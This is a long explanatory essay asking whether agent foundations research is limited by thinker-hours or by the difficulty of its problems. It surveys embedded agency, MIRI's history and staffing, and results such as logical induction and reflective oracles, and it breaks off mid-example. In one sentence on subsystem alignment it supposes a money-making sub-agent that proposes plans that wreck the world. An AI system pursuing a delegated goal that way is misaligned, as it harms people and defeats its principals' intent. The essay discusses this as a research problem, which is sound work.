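# Is agent foundations research limited by thinker-hours or by the difficulty of its problems?

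## What agent foundations studies and what the question asks

Agent foundations is theoretical research into what agents are and how they reason, decide and form concepts. An agent is, roughly, anything that models its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a person, a chess program or perhaps a company. Most people in the field do this work to make advanced AI safe, so it counts as a branch of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reliably do what people want. They use mathematics and philosophical argument and run very few experiments. The central problems have stayed open for more than a decade, and researchers disagree about whether this is because too few people have worked on them or because they are so hard that adding people would not solve them soon. The answer affects whether hiring would help and how much to expect from AI systems that think like human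 theorists but faster.

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), the independent researcher Alex Altair compares the theory he hopes for with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies what any step-by-step procedure can compute. In most sciences people also learn by building prototypes and seeing what goes wrong, but Altair thinks theory matters unusually much for AI because there may be no second chance to build a powerful system safely. Someone who expects mistakes with AI to stay correctable has much less reason to put theory first. Altair wants proofs as a means of understanding and does not hope to prove any system safe. Some questions on his list have clear practical uses. They include how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains something that pursues a goal, and whether a powerful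 system's effects could be confined to one domain.

### Embedded agency, Newcomb's problem and natural abstractions

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the field's best-known topic through two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to reason about her own decisions as part of it.

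Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, treats every program *q* that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis, gives that hypothesis the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, and the model places the agent outside its environment. Embedded agency is the study of agents in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant divide it into four parts, which they regard as aspects of one problem:

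- **Decision theory** asks what it means for an embedded agent to choose. Offer Emmy a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, the probability of her taking the five is zero, and the usual formula for what would follow if she took it comes out as 0/0.
- **Embedded world-models** are models that fit inside the world they describe. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning from evidence, starts from a list of possible worlds and strikes out those that observation contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one complete description of her world, so the true one is not on her list.
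- **Robust delegation** concerns handing a goal on to another agent. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) gives three cases: a human building an AI system, an agent relying on its future self, and an AI system building a successor more intelligent than itself.
- **Subsystem alignment** concerns an agent's own parts. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent may then propose plans that make money and wreck the world.

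The standard puzzle of decision theory is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the player would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. Yet if the predictor is right with probability *p*, players who take only the opaque box get *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and players who take both get $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. For any *p* above 0.5005, players who take only the opaque box do better on average. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which one a rational player should act on.

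The predictor is close to a fiction when the player is human, but anyone who has a program's source code can run a copy and see what it does. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same code and the same experiences, and ask whether each should choose as though it controlled both.

The researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds looking at the same world will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. A full description of a tree, for example, would give the position of every molecule, and almost none of that is useful to someone standing ten metres away. A short summary (trunk, leaves, the genetic sequence it shares with its relatives) also lets the observer predict a good deal about the next tree. Two minds that both need to predict a great deal from little memory have reason to keep the same summary, which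 English speakers call "tree". The discussion under Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* includes a variant in which a single tree is all that remains of the Earth. Much of that tree's genetic sequence would then predict nothing anywhere else, and would no longer be a natural thing to have a concept of.

If the hypothesis holds, an AI system will probably have something close to the human concepts that people want it to respect, which would make alignment much easier. The main theorem of *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. The paper also points out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because babies and their parents have much the same brains. *Abstractions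 are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. A commenter on Wentworth's post takes a middle position, that the concept "tree" may depend mostly on trees, while "justice" probably depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

### What "thinker-hours" and "difficulty" can mean

Thinker-hours are the total time competent people spend thinking about a problem. When a field has many separate questions that nobody has worked on, progress depends on this total. Agent foundations has such questions. For example, AIXI dates from 2000, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that nobody seems to have analysed in detail the most direct way to make it an embedded agent, which is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. People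 usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. We would expect gaps like this in a field with too few researchers.

Ten researchers working for one year put in as many thinker-hours as one researcher working for ten years, but they may not get equally far. Some thinking has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the result of the last, and this is measured in serial years. A commenter on Altair's agenda recalls that Einstein noticed something odd about light at sixteen and had nothing fit to publish for about ten years. Nobody knows whether ten equally able physicists could have done that work in one year. Altair expected even incremental results to take years, with material for a paper by the end of his third year.

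The total number of thinker-hours also doesn't account for differences in ability. An hour from someone with good research taste, the ability to judge which questions, definitions and approaches are worth pursuing, may be worth any number of hours from someone without it. In the comments on Altair's agenda, one person says that nobody really understands what taste is or how to acquire it, and another replies that people could learn it if they put in the effort. This disagreement matters because if taste can be taught, a shortage of able thinkers is mostly a shortage of training, which money and time can fix.

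"Intrinsic difficulty" means whatever in a problem would keep it unsolved for long even if many additional able people worked on it. The clearest case is a problem that needs a long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was well-posed, meaning it was stated precisely enough that people could agree whether an answer solved it, and it still took mathematicians about 350 years. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, by contrast, the central argument takes only a few lines once the conditions are stated, and presumably most of the work went into finding those conditions.

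Much of agent foundations is difficult because nobody has managed to state its questions properly. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cannot say, even in theory, what optimization is for an agent inside its world. Altair keeps a list of examples for testing definitions, including biological evolution, a ball rolling down a hill and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. No further fact about the ball will settle whether it is optimizing. In *Deconfusion*, the research group Dovetail describes this as normal for the field, where researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but are still too confused to define them.

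A problem may also be impossible to solve as first posed. Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can already prove the statement. A system that could certify that whatever it proves is true could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so no consistent system can do this. As a result, an agent that trusts only what it can prove cannot establish that a successor reasoning in the same system or a stronger one will never prove a falsehood. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. More researchers would not remove it, though they might find a weaker kind of trust that the theorem does not rule out.

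Whether missing evidence is a fourth source of difficulty is disputed. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, thinks it is not. He could not experiment on the powerful agents he wants to understand, because they did not exist when he wrote, but he thinks researchers already have the information they need and only lack an understanding of it. He points to Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without, as far as Altair can tell, running experiments. A critic replied under the essay that humans and current AI models are agents of a sort, that the models are easy to test, and that a theory that explains neither deserves little trust. The critic also suspects that computation was unusual among everyday notions in having a clean mathematical form, and that agency may not have one. Both argue from analogy, but if the critic is right, extra theorists who run no experiments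 will mostly produce more untested theories.

### What ten times as many researchers would change

The field is small enough that a tenfold increase is imaginable. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten researchers work on that topic full-time, so ten times as many would be enough to staff one or two university departments.

If total hours are the limit, results should come several times faster, though probably not ten times, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time explaining it. Neglected questions like the one about AIXI should be solved early. If serial years are the limit, the field would spread out over more problems and produce more side results, but the deepest problems would be solved at about the same date as before. If ability is the limit, the outcome depends largely on chance. Suppose one researcher in a thousand could find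 the idea a problem needs. Going from ten people to a hundred then raises the chance of having such a person from about 1% to about 10%, so the larger group would most likely still not include one.

If the field is limited by the intrinsic difficulty of its problems, any of these increases would bring little progress on the central ones, but the signs would depend on the kind of difficulty. If a problem needs a long proof, partial results accumulate. If it is badly posed, researchers propose rival definitions and have no way to choose between them. If a solution is impossible, they prove more negative theorems, and if evidence is scarce, they produce theories that nobody can rank. Existing work in the field can be checked for these signs to find out which limit applies.

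Both answers can be partly right. Different problems may have different limits, and difficulty is partly a matter of how many hours a problem needs, which nobody knows beforehand. A problem still open after fifty person-years of work might need sixty or six thousand. Work can also change the kind of difficulty a problem has, as when someone turns a confused question into a precise statement that can be proved. Altair accepts part of each answer. He calls agent foundations a harder type of research than ordinary science or mathematics, but he also hopes that with as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had, the field could learn enough about agents to matter. The dispute is about how much progress the next stretch of work would bring, and which kind of work would bring it.

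Imagining a fast humanlike theorist separates these limits more cleanly than a hiring drive could. This is a hypothetical AI that thinks like an able human researcher, but many times faster, and that people can copy. It is an example of what Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an online reference entry, follows Bostrom in defining the term as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom distinguishes it from a quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. At a hundred times human speed, the theorist would fit a century of consecutive thought into one calendar year, and a thousand copies would supply 100,000 thinker-years. That would end any shortage of total hours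 or serial years. Exceptional ability would stay scarce unless the original had it, experiments on the outside world would take as long as they do now, and Löb's theorem would still hold. The effect on badly posed questions is the hardest to predict, since a century of thought might produce the right definition or only many more candidates.

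## Who has worked on it, for how long, and with what result

Between 2013 and the end of 2025, people put roughly 70 to 260 researcher-years into agent foundations, depending on whom you count. A researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. By one count, about 620 people worked full-time across all of technical AI safety in 2025, most of them running experiments on existing AI models. At that size, the wider field does 260 researcher-years of work in about five months.

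Researchers at MIRI did about three-fifths of the work on agent foundations, so most of the evidence about the field's productivity comes from the history of one organisation.

### MIRI from 2013 to 2024

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent several years mainly writing and speaking about the risks of AI. It took its present name in 2013 and turned to technical research, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which reviewed its work in 2016. MIRI published its first agent foundations agenda in 2014. The organisation was small, with expenses of $1.65 million in 2015, but it planned to double its research team, having already doubled it once (MIRI 2016).

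In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions, though it said it would also continue with agent foundations (MIRI 2017). MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the new directions in general terms. The researchers wanted a new basis for AI systems that would be easier to understand and direct than gradient descent, the method of training neural networks by many small corrections. They wrote software to test their intuitions, which made the work far more like engineering than agent foundations had been. The purpose was still what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that none of those involved expected this research to die soon.

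Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the research directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried out the work badly, the subject was inherently too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. His statement was not about agent foundations, although people sometimes cite it as a verdict on that research. Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale, and MIRI named two new theoretical frameworks, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of 2020.

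A MIRI employee has also described a research push in 2020 and 2021 that put many people on one speculative idea and produced essentially nothing. This may have been the last phase of the 2017 work or a separate attempt. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 into 2021. In 2023 it began to shift towards persuading governments and the public to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

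The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter announcing this, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He said the decision process, and later the search for grants and jobs, had used up much of his research time that year.

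### Researchers outside MIRI

The other groups are tiny. In the same 2025 count of AI safety staff, CORAL has two people, Dovetail five and Orthogonal one. CORAL, founded in 2017, works on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents out of the theory of machine learning. The agenda gained people as MIRI withdrew. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that its American sister project had recently hired two researchers for it, including Alex Appel, who had developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy.

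The count covers few independent researchers and leaves out Wentworth and Lorell, so the table below uses the earlier estimate of one to ten full-time people for natural abstractions.

A yearly survey of technical AI safety gives some idea of these researchers' current output. It lists ten papers under agent foundations, ten under natural abstractions, six under the learning-theoretic agenda and four on "tiling agents", the study of how an agent can change itself or build a successor without losing its goals. Thirty papers is a respectable number for so few people, though some are short and the count doesn't measure how important the results are.

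Academic philosophers have worked on decision theory for much longer. Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, more than thirty years before MIRI began. Most of these philosophers do not work on AI, and it is hard to say how much of their time went into questions that matter for embedded agents.

### How many researcher-years this adds up to

The 2025 count gives MIRI ten full-time agent foundations researchers. It uses one staff figure for every year of an organisation's existence, so it probably overstates the early years and hides any growth. Ten is still plausible. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million would pay for 13 to 17 researchers, 9 of them core and 4 to 8 supporting. A grant of $1.5 million a year would have raised MIRI's budget from about $2 million into that range and paid for 4 to 6 more researchers, which suggests a team of 7 to 13 without the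 grant.

The low estimate below assumes five researchers at MIRI until 2016 and three afterwards, when the main effort had moved elsewhere. Both numbers are guesses. The high estimate assumes ten throughout, another ten for the engineering-heavy directions, and that everyone who left in 2024 kept working full-time.

| Group and period | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013–2016 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
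| MIRI's agent foundations work, 2017 to June 2024 | 3 × 7.5 = 22.5 | 10 × 7.5 = 75 |
| MIRI's engineering-heavy directions, 2017–2020 | 0 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Former MIRI researchers, July 2024 to end of 2025 | 0 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 |
| CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal, to end of 2025 | half of 41 = 20.5 | 41 |
| Natural abstractions, 2021–2025 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| **Total researcher-years** | **68** | **261** |

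The figure of 41 for the three small groups is the sum of each group's 2025 staff multiplied by the years since it was founded (2 × 9 for CORAL, 5 × 4 for Dovetail and 1 × 3 for Orthogonal). The low estimate halves this figure because the groups probably started smaller. The high estimate may count some people twice, since a Dovetail researcher could also work on natural abstractions. Neither estimate includes students, workshop participants or people who work on these questions in their spare time.

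Leaving out academic decision theorists matters more than any of this. If twenty philosophers had spent a quarter of their time on relevant questions from 1969 to 2025, they would have added 20 × ¼ × 56 = 280 researcher-years, more than the high estimate for everyone else. Twenty is only an illustration, but almost any reasonable number leads to the same conclusion. Able people have given decision theory a good deal of attention for over half a century, while few people have worked on embedded world-models or natural abstractions.

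### What reviewers and insiders thought of the results

Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside assessment. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Four technical advisers and eight academics (seven professors and a graduate student) took part in the reviews, and one Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

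The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written the paper they reviewed. Open Philanthropy compared the output it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Over the same 18 months, a team of five to ten researchers would have put in 7.5 to 15 researcher-years.

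The five results were a sample of MIRI's output and may understate what it achieved. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. MIRI considered one of the five, logical induction, more impressive than its older work, but that result had not yet been written up, and no outside academic reviewed it. The advisers thought a supervised student would have got substantially more done in the same time. If so, some of the slowness came from inexperience rather than from the difficulty of the problems, and better guidance could have reduced it, though a new field has few people who can give that guidance.

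Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence about MIRI's progress, and a careful outsider with 100 hours to spare could not easily tell good work from bad. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the underlying problem better than the others. He had also collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy left out older papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest.

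Open Philanthropy considered the research's relevance as well as its progress. Its advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for making AI safe, especially if deep learning produced powerful AI within twenty years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. The following year, when MIRI was already moving its main effort to the new directions, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years.

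People at MIRI have judged the agent foundations work more favourably. The employee who described the failed push of 2020 and 2021, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time, saying that it produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The newsletter announcing the team's departure also praised its work, though farewell notices usually include praise.

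These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because the judges used different standards. Open Philanthropy wanted technically impressive results that would make AI safer, while the employee was impressed by ideas that other people took up. MIRI, in its own account of deconfusion, considers a result worthwhile if it lets researchers talk coherently about a question they previously couldn't, even if nobody has a practical use for it. The early work did fairly well by that standard. None of them claimed that the team had solved the central problems.

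### Why the record does not settle the question

There is no similar field that had many more researchers, so we can't use the obvious comparison to find out whether more of them would help this one. The grant that Open Philanthropy declined to make in 2016 would have been a small test. It would have added four to six researchers for two years, or 8 to 12 researcher-years, on roughly the original agenda, with few other changes.

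MIRI changed direction as it grew. Its expenses rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to $7.7 million in 2020, though the later figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Its main project failed, but much of the new effort went into software and new foundations for AI, so the failure is little evidence of what the same money would have achieved in agent foundations. If the project had succeeded, it would have been equally hard to tell whether the extra people or the new approach was responsible.

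Secrecy makes the output even harder to measure. From 2018 MIRI kept most results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them, partly because it feared that some might help others build dangerous AI faster. It warned in 2020 that its public work was not representative of its research. In 2018, for example, Soares said that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Counting published theorems from these years would therefore underestimate what MIRI's researchers knew, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

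The policy probably also reduced how much each researcher-year contributed to the field. When MIRI adopted it, it expected more difficulty in attracting and evaluating researchers, less useful criticism from outsiders and fewer benefits for people working on the same problems elsewhere. It accepted these drawbacks because its staff said they could think more freely in private, and it expected its research to go faster overall. The failure of the main project two years later doesn't show that the policy was a mistake, since the project might have failed in public too. But two groups that cannot read each other's results will duplicate some work, and the totals in the table include the duplicated work.

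### Whether the small total or the decision to stop is better evidence

The total is too low to infer much from the fact that the problems are still open. If researchers had divided their time evenly among natural abstractions and the four parts of embedded agency, each topic would have received about 14 to 52 researcher-years, which is between a third of an academic career and slightly more than a whole one. Failure after that much work shows only that the problems aren't fairly easy. Decision theory is the exception, because philosophers have worked on it too.

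One reply is that MIRI's leaders, the people best placed to judge, gave up because they concluded that the work was too slow for the time available, not because they were short of researchers. On this view, they had money and able staff, and had watched the work for a decade.

MIRI's statements suggest that money was not what limited its research. It spent at least $5.4 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. It had held no formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had not needed one. MIRI said it changed course because alignment research, both its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

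The claim that MIRI had enough staff is much weaker. In 2017 it set out to hire ten new research staff over the following two years. At its next fundraising drive, it reported having gained two. MIRI's *2018 in review* (May 2019) put the number at three and predicted six to eight by the end of the year. These hires were mostly meant for the new directions, which were supposed to be easier to staff. In 2018 MIRI had explained that it previously knew how to speed up its research only by adding unusual mathematicians whose research taste very closely matched its own. It liked the new directions partly because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to them. So MIRI was short of people for agent foundations, but it did not believe that hiring capable researchers who lacked that research taste would fix this.

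Whether the work is "too slow" also depends on how much time is left. In 2020 Soares mentioned both how difficult alignment seemed and how soon artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might arrive. By 2024 the estimate of the time left had become more important. MIRI connected its leaders' growing pessimism to rapid progress in AI, and in an autumn 2023 poll its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. A field that needed thirty years would be too slow for that deadline whether its problems were very hard or it just had too few people.

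The deadline cannot be the whole explanation, as a commenter on the newsletter noticed, because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, and a halt is meant to gain time for research like this. The commenter asked why MIRI would not at least act as the team's fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status so that it could raise its own money. A MIRI employee, who personally thought it good that the work existed, replied that the organisation still supported some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The leaders therefore seem to have doubted the research itself as well as the time available.

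Soares and Yudkowsky also think that people should not try to align advanced AI at humanity's current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent. This implies that they see ability as the limit and would expect little from ten times as many researchers like today's. Their view is the clearest support in MIRI's record for the idea that the problems are too hard for more people to solve soon, but it is only the opinion of two people, and they have been wrong about the prospects of their own research before. In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time, but by the end of 2020 he had lost hope in the project that was supposed to do it.

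The researchers did not share the verdict of MIRI's leaders, who stopped paying for agent foundations in 2024. Garrabrant and his colleagues left MIRI intending to continue independently, and Demski wrote that he was mostly setting aside his worries about funding to return to the problems he thought most important. Someone helping them find a new home said they had not yet settled on a leadership structure or a common agenda. People who have spent years on a subject are often reluctant to leave it, so the researchers' persistence is not strong evidence that the problems are tractable.

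## Problems that yielded to a few people's work

The best evidence that agent foundations is limited by thinker-hours comes from three cases in which a few people made large advances on questions others had left open. The questions were how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, how agents can learn about each other when each is also modelling the rest, and how to infer the order of events without being given a list of variables. MIRI produced most of the decisive work.

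### Logical induction

Probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose someone knows how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π but has not had time to do it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must already be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

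A major obstacle was that nobody could say what would count as a solution. Researchers instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the 2016 paper collects 17 of them. For example, a reasoner with no way to predict a distant digit of π should give a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7. Some of the properties conflict. No computable method can have beliefs that become consistent in the limit and also become certain of every universal law as it sees more of the law's instances.

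Garrabrant and his co-authors replaced the list with a single requirement, which they explain using a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day *n* is the price at which it must buy or sell that share. A slow theorem-prover publishes new theorems every day. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and a program must be able to compute its orders for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

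A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses are calculated each day under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far allow. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents each time until the theorem-prover publishes the proof, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

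This is a weaker form of an old argument for probability theory, that a rational person should never accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the old form, a bookmaker who knew one logical fact that the person didn't could take their money, so only someone who knew all of logic was safe. Philosophers had asked for a weaker version since at least 1967, and restricting the argument to efficient traders provided one.

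It was not obvious that any reasoner could meet the new requirement, because the prices and the trades depend on each other. For example, a sentence χ can be true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. If a trader buys χ at any price below 50 cents and sells it otherwise, it trades at every price, so no price will settle the market. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore require the size of each trade to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

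For a single trader, the algorithm finds such prices as follows. Let *V*(φ) be the price of sentence φ and *T*(φ) the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, with sales counted as negative. Adjust every price to

max(0, min(1, *V*(φ) + *T*(φ))).

The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result from the early twentieth century, it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm searches rational prices until it finds some close enough to the fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*. Over any number of days, these gains add up to less than $1.

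There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm merges them into one. It pairs each trader with every possible budget and scales down the trades so that losses never exceed the budget. It then multiplies the trades of the *k*th trader with a budget of *b* dollars by 2^(−*k*−*b*) and adds up the results. Only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*, which keeps each day's calculation finite. If any one trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and can lose only a limited amount on the others. But the algorithm sets prices that let the merged trader gain almost nothing, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

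Many of the properties on the old list follow from this one requirement. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and nobody can prove that its outputs will always be among these. A logical inductor eventually gives high probability, by day *n*, to the *n*th output being 0, 1 or 2, however many years the program would need to produce it. Its price for χ approaches 50 cents. It also trusts its future beliefs. If it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 95%, it would give that statement roughly 95% or more now. Because this trust is probabilistic, it is weak enough that Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

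The algorithm is useless in practice. It finds prices by brute force, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, not to any particular day. A faster version could not fix this completely, because anyone who could calculate how long a theorem's price takes to come within a given distance of $1 could use the prices to decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a partial solution and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run but which resembles methods now in wide use.

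The advance was mainly a new definition. Choosing the right class of traders and requiring continuity made the problem solvable. The construction takes about nine pages and depends on Brouwer's theorem.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly and learn about each other. Each player starts with a set of strategies the others might be following, gives each a probability, updates these probabilities, and does whatever is best given its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that every player gives some probability to what the others are really doing, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, so that nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone.

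The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also working out best responses, so each player's set of strategies has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until its opponent defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This strategy is in the set, so the condition holds. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the set no longer contains the best response.

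To respond optimally to opponents who might be running any computable strategy, a player generally has to calculate something that no program can, so its own strategy isn't among those it considered. Two such players would each have to be more powerful than the other, which is impossible. Emmy has the same difficulty when her world contains other agents as complex as she is. From 1997 onwards, game theorists proved several theorems showing that no solution can have all of certain desirable properties.

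*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea that made a solution possible. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number *p*, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. This seems to create a paradox, since a program could use the oracle to find which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other.

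The definition avoids the paradox by letting the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. For the contrary program with *p* = ½, the oracle returns each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and either answer is allowed. The definition also leaves open how the oracle treats programs that never produce an output, so nobody can use it to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, an ability that would bring the paradox back.

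If all the players can consult the same reflective oracle, they can use it to predict opponents who also use it. The best response to any reasonable mixture of oracle-using strategies is then also an oracle-using strategy. Leike and colleagues showed that the set of oracle-using strategies includes every computable strategy. They also proved that some reflective oracle is the limit of a computable sequence of approximations, although nobody running the sequence can tell how close it is to the limit.

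They then considered players who don't know the rules of the game. Here a grain of truth is not enough, because a player who wrongly believes that some action would be disastrous may never try it and so never learn otherwise. They therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This makes players explore, and they do approach an equilibrium.

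That left an incomplete solution to the original problem, which was about players who simply do what their beliefs recommend. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to it fully correctly. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, helped write the correction. The new paper proves that such players approach equilibrium in repeated games with known rules. It also uses the same oracles to construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future actions, which answers a question that Hutter and others posed in 2023.

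### Finite factored sets

The third case starts from Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, which people can often use to infer from statistics alone which variables influence which others. Influence runs forward in time, so this also reveals something about the order of events. But somebody has to choose the variables first. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons correctly about the wrong things.

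One could try to avoid the choice by including every variable that can be defined on the possible outcomes. Even four outcomes can be grouped in 15 ways, and each grouping is a variable. Many of these variables completely determine others, and according to Garrabrant, Pearl's standard methods cannot handle that without experimental data.

His replacement describes a set of outcomes as every combination of some separate choices, which he calls factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes before another if its history is only part of the other's. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. The main theorem, in its simplest form, states that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other.

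A small example shows how this reveals an order in time. Someone sends a 0 or a 1 down a noisy line. For each transmission, we have a record of two bits, X and Y, but do not know which was sent and which was received.

| X | Y | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36% |
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 54% |

The two bits, X and Y, usually agree, but that alone doesn't show which came first. Let Z be whether they differ. They differ in 4 of every 40 records with X = 0 and 6 of every 60 with X = 1, which is 10% in both cases, so Z is independent of X. Z is not independent of Y, because the bits differ in about 14% of records with Y = 0 and 7% of those with Y = 1.

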